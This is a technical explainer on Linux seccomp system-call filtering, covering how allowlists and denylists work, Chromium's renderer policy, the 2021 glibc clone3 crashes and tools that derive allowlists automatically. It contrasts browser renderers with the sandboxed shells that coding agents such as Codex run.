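# System-call allowlists for browser renderers and for coding agents' shells

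## System calls and the ways an operating system restricts them

A sandbox is a set of limits that an operating system enforces on a running program, so that the program can do less than the person who started it. Web browsers use sandboxes to contain web pages. Coding agents, which are language models with software that runs shell commands and edits files to do programming work, use sandboxes to contain those commands. On Linux, both use much the same operating system features, but with quite different rules. A browser allows the process that draws a page to make only a few kinds of request to the operating system. A coding agent's sandbox permits most requests but restricts which files a command can write and which network destinations it can reach.

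### What a system call is

Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can operate the disk, the screen or the network card directly. A program that needs to open a file or start another process must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Between system calls, a program computes on its own memory and, apart from a few cases such as memory that two processes share, affects nothing else on the machine.

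The Linux command `cat notes.txt` prints the file `notes.txt`. In outline, `cat` first calls `openat` with the file's name. The kernel checks that the user may read the file and returns a file descriptor, a small number such as 3 that identifies the open file. `cat` then calls `read` on descriptor 3 to copy some of the file into its memory, and `write` on descriptor 1, normally the terminal, to print what it has read. It repeats these two calls until it reaches the end of the file, then calls `close`. A process can also pass a file descriptor to another process, which can then read the file without opening it itself.

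Linux identifies each system call by a number. On x86-64, the processor type in most PCs and servers, `read` is 0 and `openat` is 257. The kernel's table of calls for version 6.12, in TOMOYO Linux Cross Reference's *Linux/arch/x86/entry/syscalls/syscall_64.tbl*, has 375 entries for ordinary 64-bit programs. Seventeen have no implementation, which leaves 358 working calls. Kernel developers added about ten more between November 2024 and January 2026, so the total is now about 370. (The highest call number is larger than the count because the numbering jumps from 335 to 424.) The table mostly grows because the Linux kernel documentation's *Adding a New System Call* requires developers to support a new call indefinitely. Any one program uses only some of these calls, but by default the kernel offers all of them to every process.

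### How a seccomp filter works

The Linux feature for restricting system calls is seccomp, short for "secure computing". In its strictest mode, a process can make only four calls: `read`, `write`, one to exit and one to return from handling a signal. The kernel kills the process if it makes any other call. In *Sandboxing*, Kelly and Fuh ran the compression library zlib this way, in a separate process that read data from one pipe and wrote its output to another. They had to build it with its libraries included and write a small memory allocator for it, because the usual ways of loading libraries and allocating memory make other system calls. Few programs can run with only these four calls. For the rest, seccomp has a second mode in which the developer supplies the rules.

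Those rules take the form of a seccomp filter, a small program of at most 4,096 instructions that a process hands to the kernel. From then on the kernel runs the filter on every system call the process makes. It does so early in handling the call, as Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* explains (Chromium is the open-source browser from which Google builds Chrome), so a refused call never reaches the kernel code that would have carried it out. The filter receives the call's number, the calling convention in use, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as bare numbers, and it returns one of several results:

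- Allow. The kernel carries out the call as usual. In a variant of this result the kernel logs the call first, which helps developers find out what their program needs.
- Notify a supervisor. The kernel holds the call and sends a description of it to another process, which decides how to answer. Software that manages containers can use this to handle requests to mount a file system. A similar, older result involves a debugger.
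- Return an error. The kernel skips the call and gives the program an error number that the filter specifies.
- Trap. The kernel skips the call and sends the calling thread a signal, which the program can catch and handle with its own code.
- Kill. The kernel ends the thread, or the whole process.

The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* demonstrates a filter that returns an error for one chosen call, using `whoami`, a command that prints the user's name. When the filter refuses `execve`, the call that starts a new program, `whoami` never runs. When it refuses `write`, `whoami` runs but prints neither the name nor an error message, since both require `write`. When it refuses `preadv`, which `whoami` does not use, the name prints as normal. As the `write` case shows, a program can keep running after a call returns an error, and what the user sees then depends on how the program was written to handle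 that error.

If a filter permits a process to start others, the kernel applies the same filter to them. It also keeps the filter in place when a process replaces itself with a new program through `execve`. Without this rule, a filter on a shell would be of little use, because a shell usually runs commands by starting other programs.

Filter inheritance can be dangerous when a program runs with more privileges than the user who started it. Some programs, such as `sudo`, are marked set-user-ID, so they run with their owner's privileges (often the administrator's) no matter who starts them. Suppose an ordinary user installs a filter that intercepts `setuid`, the call such a program uses to give up its privileges, and reports success without doing anything. If the user then starts the privileged program, it inherits the filter, calls `setuid`, receives the false success result, and continues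 with full administrator rights through code whose author assumed it had none.

Linux prevents this with a setting named `no_new_privs`, which a process without administrative rights must turn on before installing a filter. Starting a program then cannot give the process any privilege it lacked, and the set-user-ID mark has no effect. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, every descendant inherits the setting and nothing can switch it off. `sudo` therefore cannot raise a command's privileges inside such a sandbox, which is generally what the sandbox's designer wants.

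A process can add more filters later if its existing ones still permit the call that installs them. The kernel runs every filter on each call and applies the strictest result (Linux kernel documentation, *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*), so additional filters can only tighten the rules. For example, if one filter refuses `connect`, the call for making a network connection, `connect` still fails even if a later filter allows everything. *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023), which presents a tool that generates filters for server programs, explains that without this restriction an attacker who had taken over a process could turn the blocked calls back on.

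### Allowlists and denylists

A system-call filter must either permit or refuse the calls it does not list. An allowlist permits only the calls it lists, while a denylist permits all calls except those it lists. The two can treat every call the writer considered the same way, but if the writer overlooked a call, an allowlist refuses it and a denylist permits it.

A denylist permits any call it does not name, including new ones. Linux gained about ten system calls after November 2024, and every existing denylist permitted each of them when it arrived. An old call can also get past a denylist in an unexpected form. Linux on x86-64 has a second calling convention, x32, which sets an extra bit in the call's number. The call `ptrace`, which lets one process control another, is number 101. Where the kernel supports x32, a denylist that names only 101 permits the same call with the bit set. The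 *seccomp(2)* manual page recommends using an allowlist whenever possible.

The drawback of an allowlist is that it breaks programs. The GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, opened files with the call `open` up to version 2.25 and has used `openat` since version 2.26. A program could therefore start making a different system call without any change to its own code. A denylist that named only `open` would have stopped blocking the library's file opens without causing an error. If an allowlist named only `open`, the program would have been unable to open files. Somebody is likely to notice that failure, though not always soon if the call sits in a part of the program that rarely runs.

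### The two purposes of a filter

A filter can limit a process's authority, meaning what the process can read, change or contact by using permitted operations as intended. *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* gives the example of a word processor that a malicious document has taken over. The word processor may be able to corrupt the file it is saving, but it should not be able to search the user's home directory for private keys.

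A filter can also shrink the kernel attack surface, which is the kernel code that a process can reach and whose bugs an attacker might exploit. The kernel runs with full privileges, so a bug that makes one obscure call do something its designers never intended may give an attacker control of the whole machine, regardless of file permissions. Rajagopalan and colleagues illustrate this with the web server Nginx. An attacker who had used a 2013 bug to take over an Nginx process could then call `clone`, which starts new processes and threads, and exploit a second bug in the kernel. Nginx needs `clone` while starting up but not while serving pages, so a filter can block this attack by disallowing the call after start-up.

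They also measured both effects on six popular servers. Depending on the server, their filters stopped 54 to 79 percent of the exploit payloads tested (the malicious actions an attacker performs after a takeover) and blocked 36 to 78 percent of the kernel vulnerabilities. Even for these single-purpose programs, many payloads and vulnerabilities remained usable.

Chromium's developers say their layers of sandboxing serve both to limit what a process can access and to expose less of the kernel to it. The Linux kernel's developers claim only the second purpose for system call filters. They write in the kernel documentation that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", and they leave rules about a program's behavior to other mechanisms.

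### Other sandbox mechanisms

Most of those other mechanisms limit a process's authority, meaning what its system calls may act on. The process can still reach much of the kernel code that handles those calls.

A namespace is a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of some part of the system, such as the files, the other processes or the network. Chromium starts its renderers, the processes that draw pages, in new process and network namespaces, so they cannot see other processes or use the network directly.

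Bubblewrap is a Linux tool that starts a command inside new namespaces with a chosen view of the file system. For instance, it can make the whole disk read-only for the command except for one project directory.

Landlock, also on Linux, lets an unprivileged process limit its own access to file paths and network ports. The process specifies which operations it may perform under each directory, and its descendants inherit the limits.

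Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, uses a text profile that lists the operations a process may and may not perform, such as writing under a particular path. Because the profile is text, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can easily generate a different one when the rules need to change. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen contrasts this with Windows, where rewriting file permissions is slow.

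AppContainer is the native Windows sandbox. Applications that run in it declare in advance what they need, and an application that has not declared network access, for example, does not get it.

### A renderer and a coding agent's shell

A renderer is the browser process that parses a page, runs its scripts and turns it into pixels. Its input comes from whatever site the user opens and includes code written by strangers. Renderers are also large and complicated, so we can safely assume they contain bugs. Kelly and Fuh, writing about software libraries rather than browsers, explain that malicious input that exploits a bug can give an attacker control of the process, which on mainstream operating systems has inherited all of its user's authority. Browser security engineers therefore usually assume that the renderer is already hostile and that the sandbox has to contain it.

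For a coding agent, the process to restrict is a shell. Say a user asks the agent to fix a failing test. The model, which typically runs on a company's servers, replies with a command such as `npm test`. Software on the user's computer starts a shell and gives it the command. The shell starts the package manager npm, npm starts the test runner, and the test runner may start a compiler or a program the agent just wrote. The output goes back to the model, which produces the next command. A process and every process it starts, directly or indirectly, form a process tree. In Wiesen's account of Codex, the sandbox's limits apply to the whole tree. Without a sandbox, Codex can do anything its user can do. The model may choose a harmful command by mistake, and a sensible command may run malicious code.

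So there are good reasons to distrust both processes, and a seccomp filter would technically work on either, since a shell's descendants inherit it. Wiesen rejected AppContainer for Codex because it suits applications with known, narrow needs, whereas an agent runs shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else it chooses. The same contrast may apply to lists of system calls. A renderer is a fixed program, whose developers know all its code when they write the sandbox rules, while a shell is open-ended because it starts other programs that nobody has listed in advance. Is that difference enough to explain why the renderer gets a short list of system calls and the shell does not?

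## What a Chromium renderer may ask of the kernel

A Chromium renderer on a 64-bit Linux PC may make about 100 of the kernel's roughly 370 system calls, almost 30 of them only with certain arguments. It cannot open a file by name, connect to a server or start another program. When a page needs a file or a connection, the renderer has to request it from another Chromium process. The rules are public C++ code, and the developers' comments give the reasons for many of them.

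### The order of decision

In Chromium 139, the rules specific to renderers are in a short file, Chromium's *bpf_renderer_policy_linux.cc* (2013). (The year comes from the copyright notice, but the developers have kept changing this file and the others cited below.) On x86-64 it has rules for 15 calls and passes the rest to a second file, Chromium's *bpf_base_policy_linux.cc* (2013). The second file has a rule for only one call, `set_robust_list`, which is part of the kernel's support for locks. The developers allow this call because the policy further down would refuse it with an error, and Chromium makes it so often that the refusals would fill the log on a machine that records them.

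Everything else goes to the baseline policy of Chromium (2013), which is the starting point for all the browser's sandboxed processes on Linux. It applies its rules from top to bottom, and the first rule that fits a call decides it. In outline:

1. It permits the calls in a dozen or so sets, such as `read` and `close`, whatever their arguments.
2. It takes about thirty other calls one at a time, and for most of these it looks at the arguments.
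3. It returns an error for whole families of calls, including those that take a file path, those that set up network connections and those that change the process's privileges.
4. It crashes the process for anything left over.

The order matters for a few calls. The baseline alone would crash a process that called `sysinfo`, which reports how much memory the machine has and how busy it is, but the renderer file comes first and permits it. `memfd_create`, which makes a file that exists only in memory, belongs to the file-system family that step 3 refuses. Chromium's processes need it to share memory with each other, so the baseline permits it by name in step 2.

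The baseline also lists over twenty families of calls that crash the process, such as those for debugging. Removing them from the list would not change the policy's behavior, because its last line crashes the process on any call not handled earlier.

When the sandbox starts, Chromium uses this C++ code to work out the answer for every call number and compiles the answers into one seccomp filter, rather than running the code each time a renderer makes a system call. The filter contains the process's own identifier as a fixed number, so it can later check that the process is sending a signal only to itself. A policy is therefore valid only for the process that created it, as Chromium's *baseline policy* warns. *Baseline policy* also describes the baseline as "somewhat arbitrary", a reasonable common ground for running most code in a sandbox.

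### The permitted calls

Chromium's *syscall sets* (2013) defines the families. Many entries apply only to certain processors, so the count below covers only x86-64 and includes each call once, even if two files permit it. The sets in step 1 contain 58 calls. The baseline permits five more by name with any arguments, the middle file permits one, and the renderer file adds ten, for a total of 74. The renderer can make another 29 calls if their arguments pass a check.

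| Purpose | Any arguments | Certain arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 9: `brk`, `munmap`, `mremap`, `mlock`, `munlock`, `mseal`, `mincore`, `memfd_create`, `pkey_free` | 5: `mmap`, `mprotect`, `pkey_mprotect`, `pkey_alloc`, `madvise` |
| Using open descriptors | 18: `read`, `readv`, `pread64`, `write`, `writev`, `pwrite64`, `recvfrom`, `recvmsg`, `lseek`, `fstat`, `ftruncate`, `fsync`, `fdatasync`, `close`, `dup`, `dup2`, `dup3`, `shutdown` | 7: `sendto`, `sendmsg`, `fcntl`, `ioctl`, `socketpair`, `getsockopt`, `setsockopt` |
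| Waiting for events | 11: `poll`, `ppoll`, `select`, `pselect6`, five `epoll` calls, `eventfd`, `eventfd2` | 0 |
| Threads, scheduling and exit | 11: `exit`, `exit_group`, `wait4`, `waitid`, `sched_yield`, `pause`, `nanosleep`, `rseq`, `set_robust_list`, `sched_get_priority_max`, `sched_get_priority_min` | 8: `clone`, `futex`, `getpriority`, `setpriority`, `sched_getaffinity`, `sched_getparam`, `sched_getscheduler`, `sched_setscheduler` |
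| Signals | 6: `rt_sigaction`, `rt_sigprocmask`, `rt_sigreturn`, `rt_sigtimedwait`, `sigaltstack`, `restart_syscall` | 3: `kill`, `tgkill`, `rt_tgsigqueueinfo` |
| Clocks | 3: `gettimeofday`, `time`, `times` | 3: `clock_gettime`, `clock_getres`, `clock_nanosleep` |
| Identity, limits and system information | 16: twelve calls such as `getpid` and `getuid`, plus `uname`, `sysinfo`, `getrlimit`, `setrlimit` | 3: `prlimit64`, `prctl`, `getrandom` |
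| Total | 74 | 29 |

The total for any single release may differ by a few calls, because the copies of these files date from slightly different times. The count leaves out `pipe` and `pipe2`, whose treatment has changed between versions. The list also keeps changing. A later change to Chromium permits one request of `arch_prctl`, a call specific to this type of processor.

None of the 103 calls opens an existing file by its name. The largest group acts on descriptors the process already has. A few others create descriptors, but only for things the process makes for itself, such as a block of shared memory or a pair of connected sockets. A renderer can therefore work with a file in many ways, but only after something else has opened it.

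### Checks on arguments

Some system calls do very different things depending on their arguments. Linux uses `clone`, for example, to create both threads and processes. A renderer needs threads, for example to decode an image while a script runs, but has no reason to create processes. A program tells `clone` what to create by setting flags. When the GNU C library creates a thread, it always sets the same nine flags, including one for sharing memory with the caller and one for belonging to the same process. According to Chromium's *syscall parameters restrictions* (2013), the filter on Linux PCs permits `clone` with exactly those nine flags, returns an error if the flags are those of an ordinary attempt to create a process, and crashes the renderer for any other combination.

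`ioctl` is broader still. It is the general-purpose call for device drivers, each of which can define requests of its own, and the developers note beside it in the source that it "can be very powerful". A renderer may make three requests:

- `TCGETS` reads the settings of a terminal.
- `FIONREAD` asks how many bytes are waiting on a descriptor.
- `DMA_BUF_IOCTL_SYNC` coordinates access to a memory buffer shared with a device, such as a graphics card.

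With any other request number, the renderer crashes.

The checks on memory calls mostly exclude unusual options. Chromium allows eight flags for `mmap`, which gives a process more memory or makes a file's contents appear in its memory. The developers deliberately left out `MAP_HUGETLB`, which asks for memory in very large pages, and newer flags such as `MAP_POPULATE`. `mprotect` may change only whether the process can read, write or execute a piece of memory; the developers wanted to exclude "weird undocumented flags". Chromium permits five kinds of advice through `madvise`, which tells the kernel how a program expects to use some memory, and returns an error for the rest.

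None of these checks stops a renderer from creating new machine code and running it. The filter allows `mprotect` to make memory executable and does not check the `mmap` argument that does the same. Chromium's JavaScript engine, V8, needs this because it translates scripts into machine code while the page is open. An attacker who has taken over a renderer can presumably use it too, to run any computation inside the process, and the filter limits only the system calls that computation can make.

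`prctl` is another collection of unrelated operations. On Linux PCs a renderer may use it to read or set a thread's name and the process's "dumpable" flag, which affects whether other processes may trace it. If the renderer tries to use `prctl` to let another process trace it, the call returns an error. Any other `prctl` operation crashes the renderer. `socketpair` creates two connected sockets, and the filter permits it only for local sockets, which carry data between processes on the same machine.

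Several further checks confine a call to the process that makes it. A renderer can use `kill` to signal only itself, can change only its own resource limits, and can read eight named clocks but no clock belonging to another process. These rules limit authority, as does the rule on `clone`. The rules on memory flags seem aimed more at reducing the kernel's attack surface, because rarely used options lead to rarely used kernel code, where bugs may have gone unnoticed. The developers give a similar reason for their rule on `fcntl`, which changes the settings of an open descriptor. They do not permit flags "with a history of trouble", such as `O_DIRECT`, which bypasses the kernel's file cache.

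The developers have not been able to restrict every call this tightly. Threads use `futex` to wait for each other, and nearly every multithreaded program depends on it. The filter permits only some `futex` operations, but the developers acknowledge in a comment that calls of this kind are difficult to restrict and that "there is attack surface here".

### Errors, missing calls and crashes

Chromium refuses calls in three ways, and the choice depends largely on what the calling code is likely to do next.

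If the caller can manage without the call, the filter usually returns the error `EPERM`, "operation not permitted". For example, `sendfile` copies data from one descriptor to another inside the kernel. A program that gets `EPERM` from it can use `read` and `write` instead, and the developers say they chose the error for that reason. Calls that open, rename or delete files also return `EPERM`, as do those that create network sockets or start a process. Libraries often make these calls routinely, and most can carry on after a failure. However, according to the developers' notes, `EPERM` is not a valid error for `stat`, `access` and several other calls, so a program may get an error that the documentation doesn't list for that call.

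For a few newer calls, the filter returns `ENOSYS`, the error a kernel gives for a call it does not implement. One of these is `clone3`, a newer version of `clone`. `clone` receives its flags as a number, but `clone3` receives the address of a structure in memory that contains them. A seccomp filter can read the address but not the structure, so it cannot distinguish a request for a thread from a request for a process. If the filter returned `EPERM`, the C library would probably treat thread creation as having failed. With `ENOSYS`, the library falls back to `clone`, as it would on a kernel too old for `clone3`, and the filter can check the flags.

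The filter treats `statx`, which reports a file's size, dates and other properties, in a similar way. On some platforms the GNU C library tries `statx` first, even for a file that is already open. The filter returns `ENOSYS` for the usual form of the request, and the library falls back to an older call. The developers saw no reason yet to support `pidfd_open`, which creates a descriptor that refers to a process, and decided to "pretend" that it does not exist.

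The third kind of refusal is a deliberate crash, which happens if the renderer tries to debug another process, mount a file system, load code into the kernel, restart the machine or use the kernel's key store. The renderer also crashes on any call that appears in none of the sets. These unlisted calls include those for `io_uring`, an interface that lets a program queue file and network operations in memory it shares with the kernel. A seccomp filter cannot inspect the operations in that queue, so permitting `io_uring` could let a process get around many of the other rules.

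The crash uses seccomp's trap result, with a handler that runs inside the renderer. In Chromium's *sigsys handlers* (2013), the handler first records the call's number and first four arguments. It then causes the crash by writing to a memory address that the process almost certainly does not have. The handler builds this address from the call's number and parts of the first two arguments, and the address appears in the crash report, so a developer can see which call was missing from the list. For example, if a renderer calls `ptrace`, number 101, with the arguments 16 and 1234 to attach to process 1234, the handler writes to address `0xd210065`, whose last three digits, `065`, are 101 in hexadecimal.

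An attacker who controls the renderer could probably replace the handler to avoid the crash, since the renderer may change its signal handlers. This would not help much, because the kernel has already skipped the call by the time the handler runs.

Chromium also uses traps to make some harmless calls work. `fstat` returns the properties of an open file, and the baseline permits it. Around 2021, however, the GNU C library began turning `fstat` calls into `fstatat` calls, which can also look up a file by its path. For an open file, the library passes an empty path, but the filter can read only the path's address and cannot check that the path is empty. Denton (2021), in *Linux sandbox*, called `fstatat` "seccomp-hostile". Chromium therefore traps the call and passes it to a handler inside the process, which can read the path. If the path is empty and the right flag is set, the handler calls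 `fstat` instead. Otherwise, the program gets an error. This is safe even if the handler is compromised, because the renderer could already call `fstat` directly.

Chromium handles `execve` under its rule for file-system calls because it takes the path of the new program, so a renderer that calls it gets `EPERM`. The newer `execveat` can start a program from an open descriptor without a path, so it could run a program that the renderer had written into an in-memory file created with `memfd_create`. But `execveat` is in none of Chromium's sets, so a renderer that calls it crashes. A hijacked renderer therefore cannot start a shell, either in a new process or in place of itself.

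Chromium also tests some of these refusals when a renderer starts. In Chromium's *sandbox_seccomp_bpf_linux.cc* (2012), the renderer tries to change the permissions of a file descriptor that cannot exist. Without a sandbox, the kernel would report a bad descriptor. With the filter, the call must fail with `EPERM`, or the renderer stops. In debug builds, the renderer also tries to open `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of users, and to create a kind of socket used for configuring the network. Both attempts must also fail with `EPERM`.

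### The empty namespaces behind the filter

If the filter had a mistake in it and let `openat` through, a renderer would still find no files to open. Before the renderer starts work, Chromium places it in namespaces where there is nothing to see. In the version that Chromium documents most fully, a small program with administrator rights, `chrome-sandbox`, sets this up:

- It enters new process and network namespaces.
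- It has a helper process change the root directory, the top of the tree in which the process looks for files, to an empty read-only directory.
- It marks itself as not dumpable, so an ordinary process cannot trace it.
- It gives up its special privileges and returns to being the ordinary user.

How much of this works depends on the kernel, and newer kernels support more of it.

The filter and the namespaces deliberately overlap. The filter blocks the creation of network sockets, and a socket created in the empty network namespace would have no direct connection to the outside anyway. The filter lets a renderer send signals only to itself, and the process namespace hides the other processes. But the namespaces cannot replace the filter, because only the filter reduces the number of available system calls to about 100.

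Chromium does not use Landlock to limit which file paths a process can reach. Its developers write that they would like to, and they point to two proposals, one a general assessment and the other a policy for the GPU process, which draws graphics. A renderer would probably gain little, since it cannot open any files by path. Landlock seems more useful for processes that need only some files, such as the GPU process.

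### Loading a page with a font and an image

Suppose a page contains text in a font installed on the user's computer and a photograph from the page's server. The renderer needs a file for the font and a network connection for the photograph, but it can't open either itself. Chromium has changed how it divides this work among its processes over time, but in outline, the renderer gets the font and the photograph as follows.

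When the user opens the page, a network process downloads it. This process has a different seccomp policy from the renderer's because it has to make connections. It passes the page's text to the renderer, which parses it. Parsing is mostly computation, but the renderer also makes system calls to get memory and perhaps to start a few extra threads.

To display the paragraph, the renderer needs a font file, but it would get `EPERM` if it called `openat` on that file. Instead, it uses `sendmsg` to send a request identifying the font over a local socket that has been open since the renderer started, and waits for the reply with a call such as `epoll_wait`. A process outside the renderer's sandbox finds the file, opens it for reading, and sends back a file descriptor. The renderer receives the descriptor with `recvmsg`, gets the file's size with `fstat`, and maps the contents into its memory with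 `mmap` so that it can read the shapes of the letters. The descriptor is read-only and doesn't give the renderer access to any other file in the same directory.

Firefox's filter instead traps calls that open files, according to Mozilla's source code. A handler inside the process sends the path to a broker, a separate process that can open the file on its behalf. The broker returns a descriptor, and the calling code continues as though `openat` had worked. Libraries that open files themselves therefore don't have to be rewritten to send requests. Chromium also uses a broker, for its GPU process, which caused a problem in 2021. The broker's handling of `fstatat` took precedence over the code that turns `fstatat` calls back into `fstat`, and Denton had to fix the conflict.

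To load the photograph, the renderer sends its address to the network process, which connects to the server, downloads the file and passes the bytes back, typically through shared memory. The renderer then decodes the image into pixels. Image formats are complicated, and their decoders have often had security bugs, but decoding needs hardly anything from the kernel beyond memory and threads. Finally, the renderer sends drawing instructions to the GPU process, which puts the paragraph and the photograph on the screen.

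Suppose the photograph is malicious and exploits a bug in the decoder. The attacker's code then runs inside the renderer, under the same filter and in the same empty namespaces. It can read whatever the renderer holds in memory, including the page, but it cannot open the user's private keys. It can also send the other processes any message a renderer can, so those processes have to check each request before acting on it. To control the rest of the machine, the attacker would normally need a second bug, in one of those processes or in the kernel code the renderer can still reach.

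## When a complete list of system calls can be written

To write an allowlist, a developer has to know every system call the program will make, including those in code that rarely runs. Chromium's developers warn that the list must be exhaustive and cover "both code you did write and code you didn't write". Code the developer didn't write is harder to cover, because a large program contains so much of it, including the C library.

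### What makes a program fixed

A renderer can be treated as a fixed program, one whose code is all known in advance, even though it runs scripts its developers have never seen. A script in a web page cannot normally make a system call itself. It can only use functions that the browser provides, for example to draw a line or set a timer, and the browser's own code makes any system calls needed. The same list therefore works for new websites. An attacker who exploits a bug in the renderer can attempt calls that are not on the list, but the filter should refuse them.

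Knowing the code makes a complete list possible in principle. In practice, a short list also depends on several other conditions:

- The program starts no other programs. A child process inherits its parent's filter, so the parent's list would have to include the child's calls too.
- One vendor controls the program and can change either the code or the list when they conflict. Chromium's developers did not have to permit `openat` so that renderers could load fonts, because they could write code that asks another process for the file.
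- Tests run under the sandbox, so that a missing call makes a test fail before release. Chromium's developers recommend very good test coverage for this reason.
- Users' machines send crash reports. These reveal calls that never occur on the vendor's own machines, which may have different libraries or hardware.
- The vendor updates the filter and the program together. Chrome's filter is part of the browser, so a release that starts making a new call can also permit it.

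Tests, crash reports and joint updates make omissions easier to find and repair, but they do not guarantee that a list is complete. Omissions will keep appearing as long as the software keeps changing.

### How a new C library broke Chrome

On desktop Linux, even Chrome does not fully meet these conditions. It uses the C library installed on the user's machine, which the Linux distribution updates on its own schedule. In August 2021, Chrome began crashing on machines with a new version of this library, glibc 2.34, although Chrome itself had not changed.

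Before version 2.34, glibc created threads with `clone`. Version 2.34 tried `clone3` first and fell back to `clone` only if `clone3` failed with `ENOSYS`. Chromium's filter did not yet have a rule for `clone3`, so it crashed the process before glibc could fall back.

Because a filter cannot inspect the flags of `clone3`, Denton made Chromium's filter return `ENOSYS` instead of permitting the call. Lissy (2021) made the same change to Firefox at about the same time, on 9 June 2021 (*Bug 1715254*). Both fixes existed before glibc 2.34 came out that August, but Chrome 92, the current version at the time, did not include Denton's.

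The Linux distribution Fedora collects crash reports from its users' machines. Fedora's *Crash in __clone3* records 336,925 crashes from August to December 2021. About 284,000 involved Chrome, nearly all of them in a single release of version 92, while versions 93 to 96 account for only 59. Most of the rest involved Qt WebEngine, a copy of Chromium's engine that other applications embed. Fedora counted only 25 unique reports, so a few machines probably crashed repeatedly, and the figures do not show how many people had the problem.

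Some packagers added Denton's fix without waiting for the next version. On 16 August, RPM Fusion, which provides additional software for Fedora, was adding it to its own copy of Chromium 92. The fix was six lines long, including two lines of comments.

The same call also caused trouble in Docker, which runs programs in containers. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the system but shares the system's kernel. On GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software, Docker's filter returned `EPERM` for `clone3`. The new glibc treated this as a real failure and did not try `clone`. In July 2021, Weimer asked other glibc developers in *RFC* whether they should disable `clone3` for the coming release.

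The cause seems to have been a rule in runc, the program that starts Docker's containers. If an unlisted call's number was higher than every number in the filter, runc returned `ENOSYS`, on the assumption that whoever wrote the filter had not known about the call. It refused other unlisted calls with `EPERM`. Docker's developers had recently permitted two harmless calls, `close_range` and `epoll_pwait2`, whose numbers are higher than that of `clone3`, so runc apparently began refusing `clone3` with `EPERM`. Berrangé, who took part in the discussion, was not entirely sure of this explanation, but proposed adding `clone3` to Docker's list with `ENOSYS` as the error to return, so that the result would no longer depend on runc's rule.

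In a discussion at openSUSE (2021), another Linux distribution, one participant complained that most projects using seccomp "don't really think about the future, but only the past", permitting the calls in use at the time and refusing everything else with `EPERM`. The participant recommended returning `ENOSYS` for unknown calls.

That default would have prevented the `clone3` crashes. But when the sandbox deliberately crashes the process, developers learn about the blocked call. In *Fix current seccomp failures*, Denton (2022) responded to crashes from two more calls. Neither Chromium nor glibc used the first, `pidfd_open`, so some other code in the process must have called it. Denton made it return `ENOSYS`. The second, `sched_getaffinity`, reports the processors a thread may run on. Denton saw too little reason to block it and permitted it with restrictions. Chromium's developers note in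 a comment beside this rule that threading libraries use such scheduling calls and that Abseil, Google's general-purpose C++ library, uses them heavily.

Copies of Chromium inside other software also need their filters updated. In February 2021, *Sandbox* (Vogt, 2021) patched the copy in Qt WebEngine because its filter did not handle `statx`, which glibc had begun using in more places. Denton made a similar change to Chromium itself in July.

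Chromium's list is therefore complete only for particular versions of the browser and the libraries it uses. The developers have kept the list short because each change in glibc affected only one or two calls, and they could usually make glibc fall back to a call they already permitted. They also had only a single, known program to repair.

### Deriving a list from a program's code

Few programs have a team that maintains a system-call list by hand, so researchers have built tools that derive lists automatically, either by analyzing a program's code or by recording the system calls it makes when it runs.

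Static analysis examines the code without running it. On x86-64, a program puts a system call's number in a particular register and then executes the `syscall` instruction. A typical tool finds every such instruction in the program and its libraries, then works backward through the code to find the number. It also builds a graph of which functions call which, and keeps only the system calls that the program can reach from its starting point. Without this last step, the list would be almost useless, because the C library contains code for nearly every system call.

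Static analysis tends to permit too much, mainly because of function pointers. A program can store the address of a function and call it later, and the tool often cannot determine which function that will be, so it has to allow for several. For example, the C functions `read` and `write` take similar arguments, so a tool that matches functions by argument types will permit both if the program calls either through a pointer.

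Static analysis can also miss system calls made by code that isn't available to analyze. A program may load a library named only in a configuration file, or generate machine code while running.

The other method is to run the program and record its system calls. The resulting list includes only calls the program made, but it misses any made only by code that did not run. A server might work for months under a filter built from this list and then fail the first time its disk fills up, because the disk never filled up during the recording.

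An early study, *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020), describes a tool that derives a list from source code or a compiled program and can then correct it with recorded runs. The researchers tested it on 18 programs, including ten small command-line utilities, the version-control tool git and the web server Nginx. On average, the filters blocked 302 of Linux 5.0's 349 system calls when derived from source code and 288 when derived from the compiled program.

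They also ran the programs, using test suites where these existed, to see how many of the permitted calls each one made:

| Program | Calls permitted, from source code | Calls made in tests |
|---|---|---|
| `true`, which does nothing and reports success | 3 | 1 |
| `ls`, which lists files | 24 | 14 |
| mutool, which processes PDF files | 61 | 16 |
| git | 82 | 42 |
| sqlite3, a database | 92 | 72 |
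| Nginx | 105 | 48 |

The tests did not run all of the code, so some of the unused calls may still be necessary. The test suite of the video converter FFmpeg, for example, executed 59 percent of the program's lines.

`git diff` and `git log` failed under the derived filters because they start another program, which inherited git's filter and made calls that git itself did not need. Both commands worked after the researchers recorded their system calls and added the missing ones. The analysis of the compiled sqlite3 program missed 13 calls, which the researchers also found by recording. They attribute their tool's omissions to unusual cases that a finished version could handle.

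They also ran a website on a filtered copy of Nginx for six months. It served about 100,000 requests without attempting a forbidden call. This is encouraging but fairly modest evidence, because it covers one server in one configuration, handling about 550 requests a day.

A mistake in the analysis can leave many system calls off the list. Canella and colleagues tested an earlier tool, sysfilter, on a copy of the database server Redis that had its libraries built in. Sysfilter found 12 system calls, but Redis made at least 35 in their tests. The tool had wrongly excluded the program's main function, so it didn't analyze most of the program.

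In *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 100 programs written in C or C++. Eighty were common utilities such as `ls` and `ps`, and 20 came from popular Docker containers. Their static lists permitted an average of 87 of 335 calls per program. When they ran each program repeatedly with different inputs, it made an average of only 14 different calls.

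A program might occasionally need one of the other 73, so they check how the program arrives at the call rather than blocking it outright. When a program makes a rarely used call for the first time, a module in the kernel reads the program's stack, which records the functions that are waiting for others to finish. The module allows the call if the sequence of library functions matches one that the static analysis found, and refuses it otherwise. An attacker who jumps straight to the instruction that makes the call will usually leave the wrong sequence on the stack.

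All 100 programs ran properly, and the checks added about 1 percent to their running time. The database MySQL triggered the most checks, with seven calls that had not appeared in the earlier recordings. The method requires a kernel module and a specially compiled C library. An attacker who can forge the whole stack could still evade the checks.

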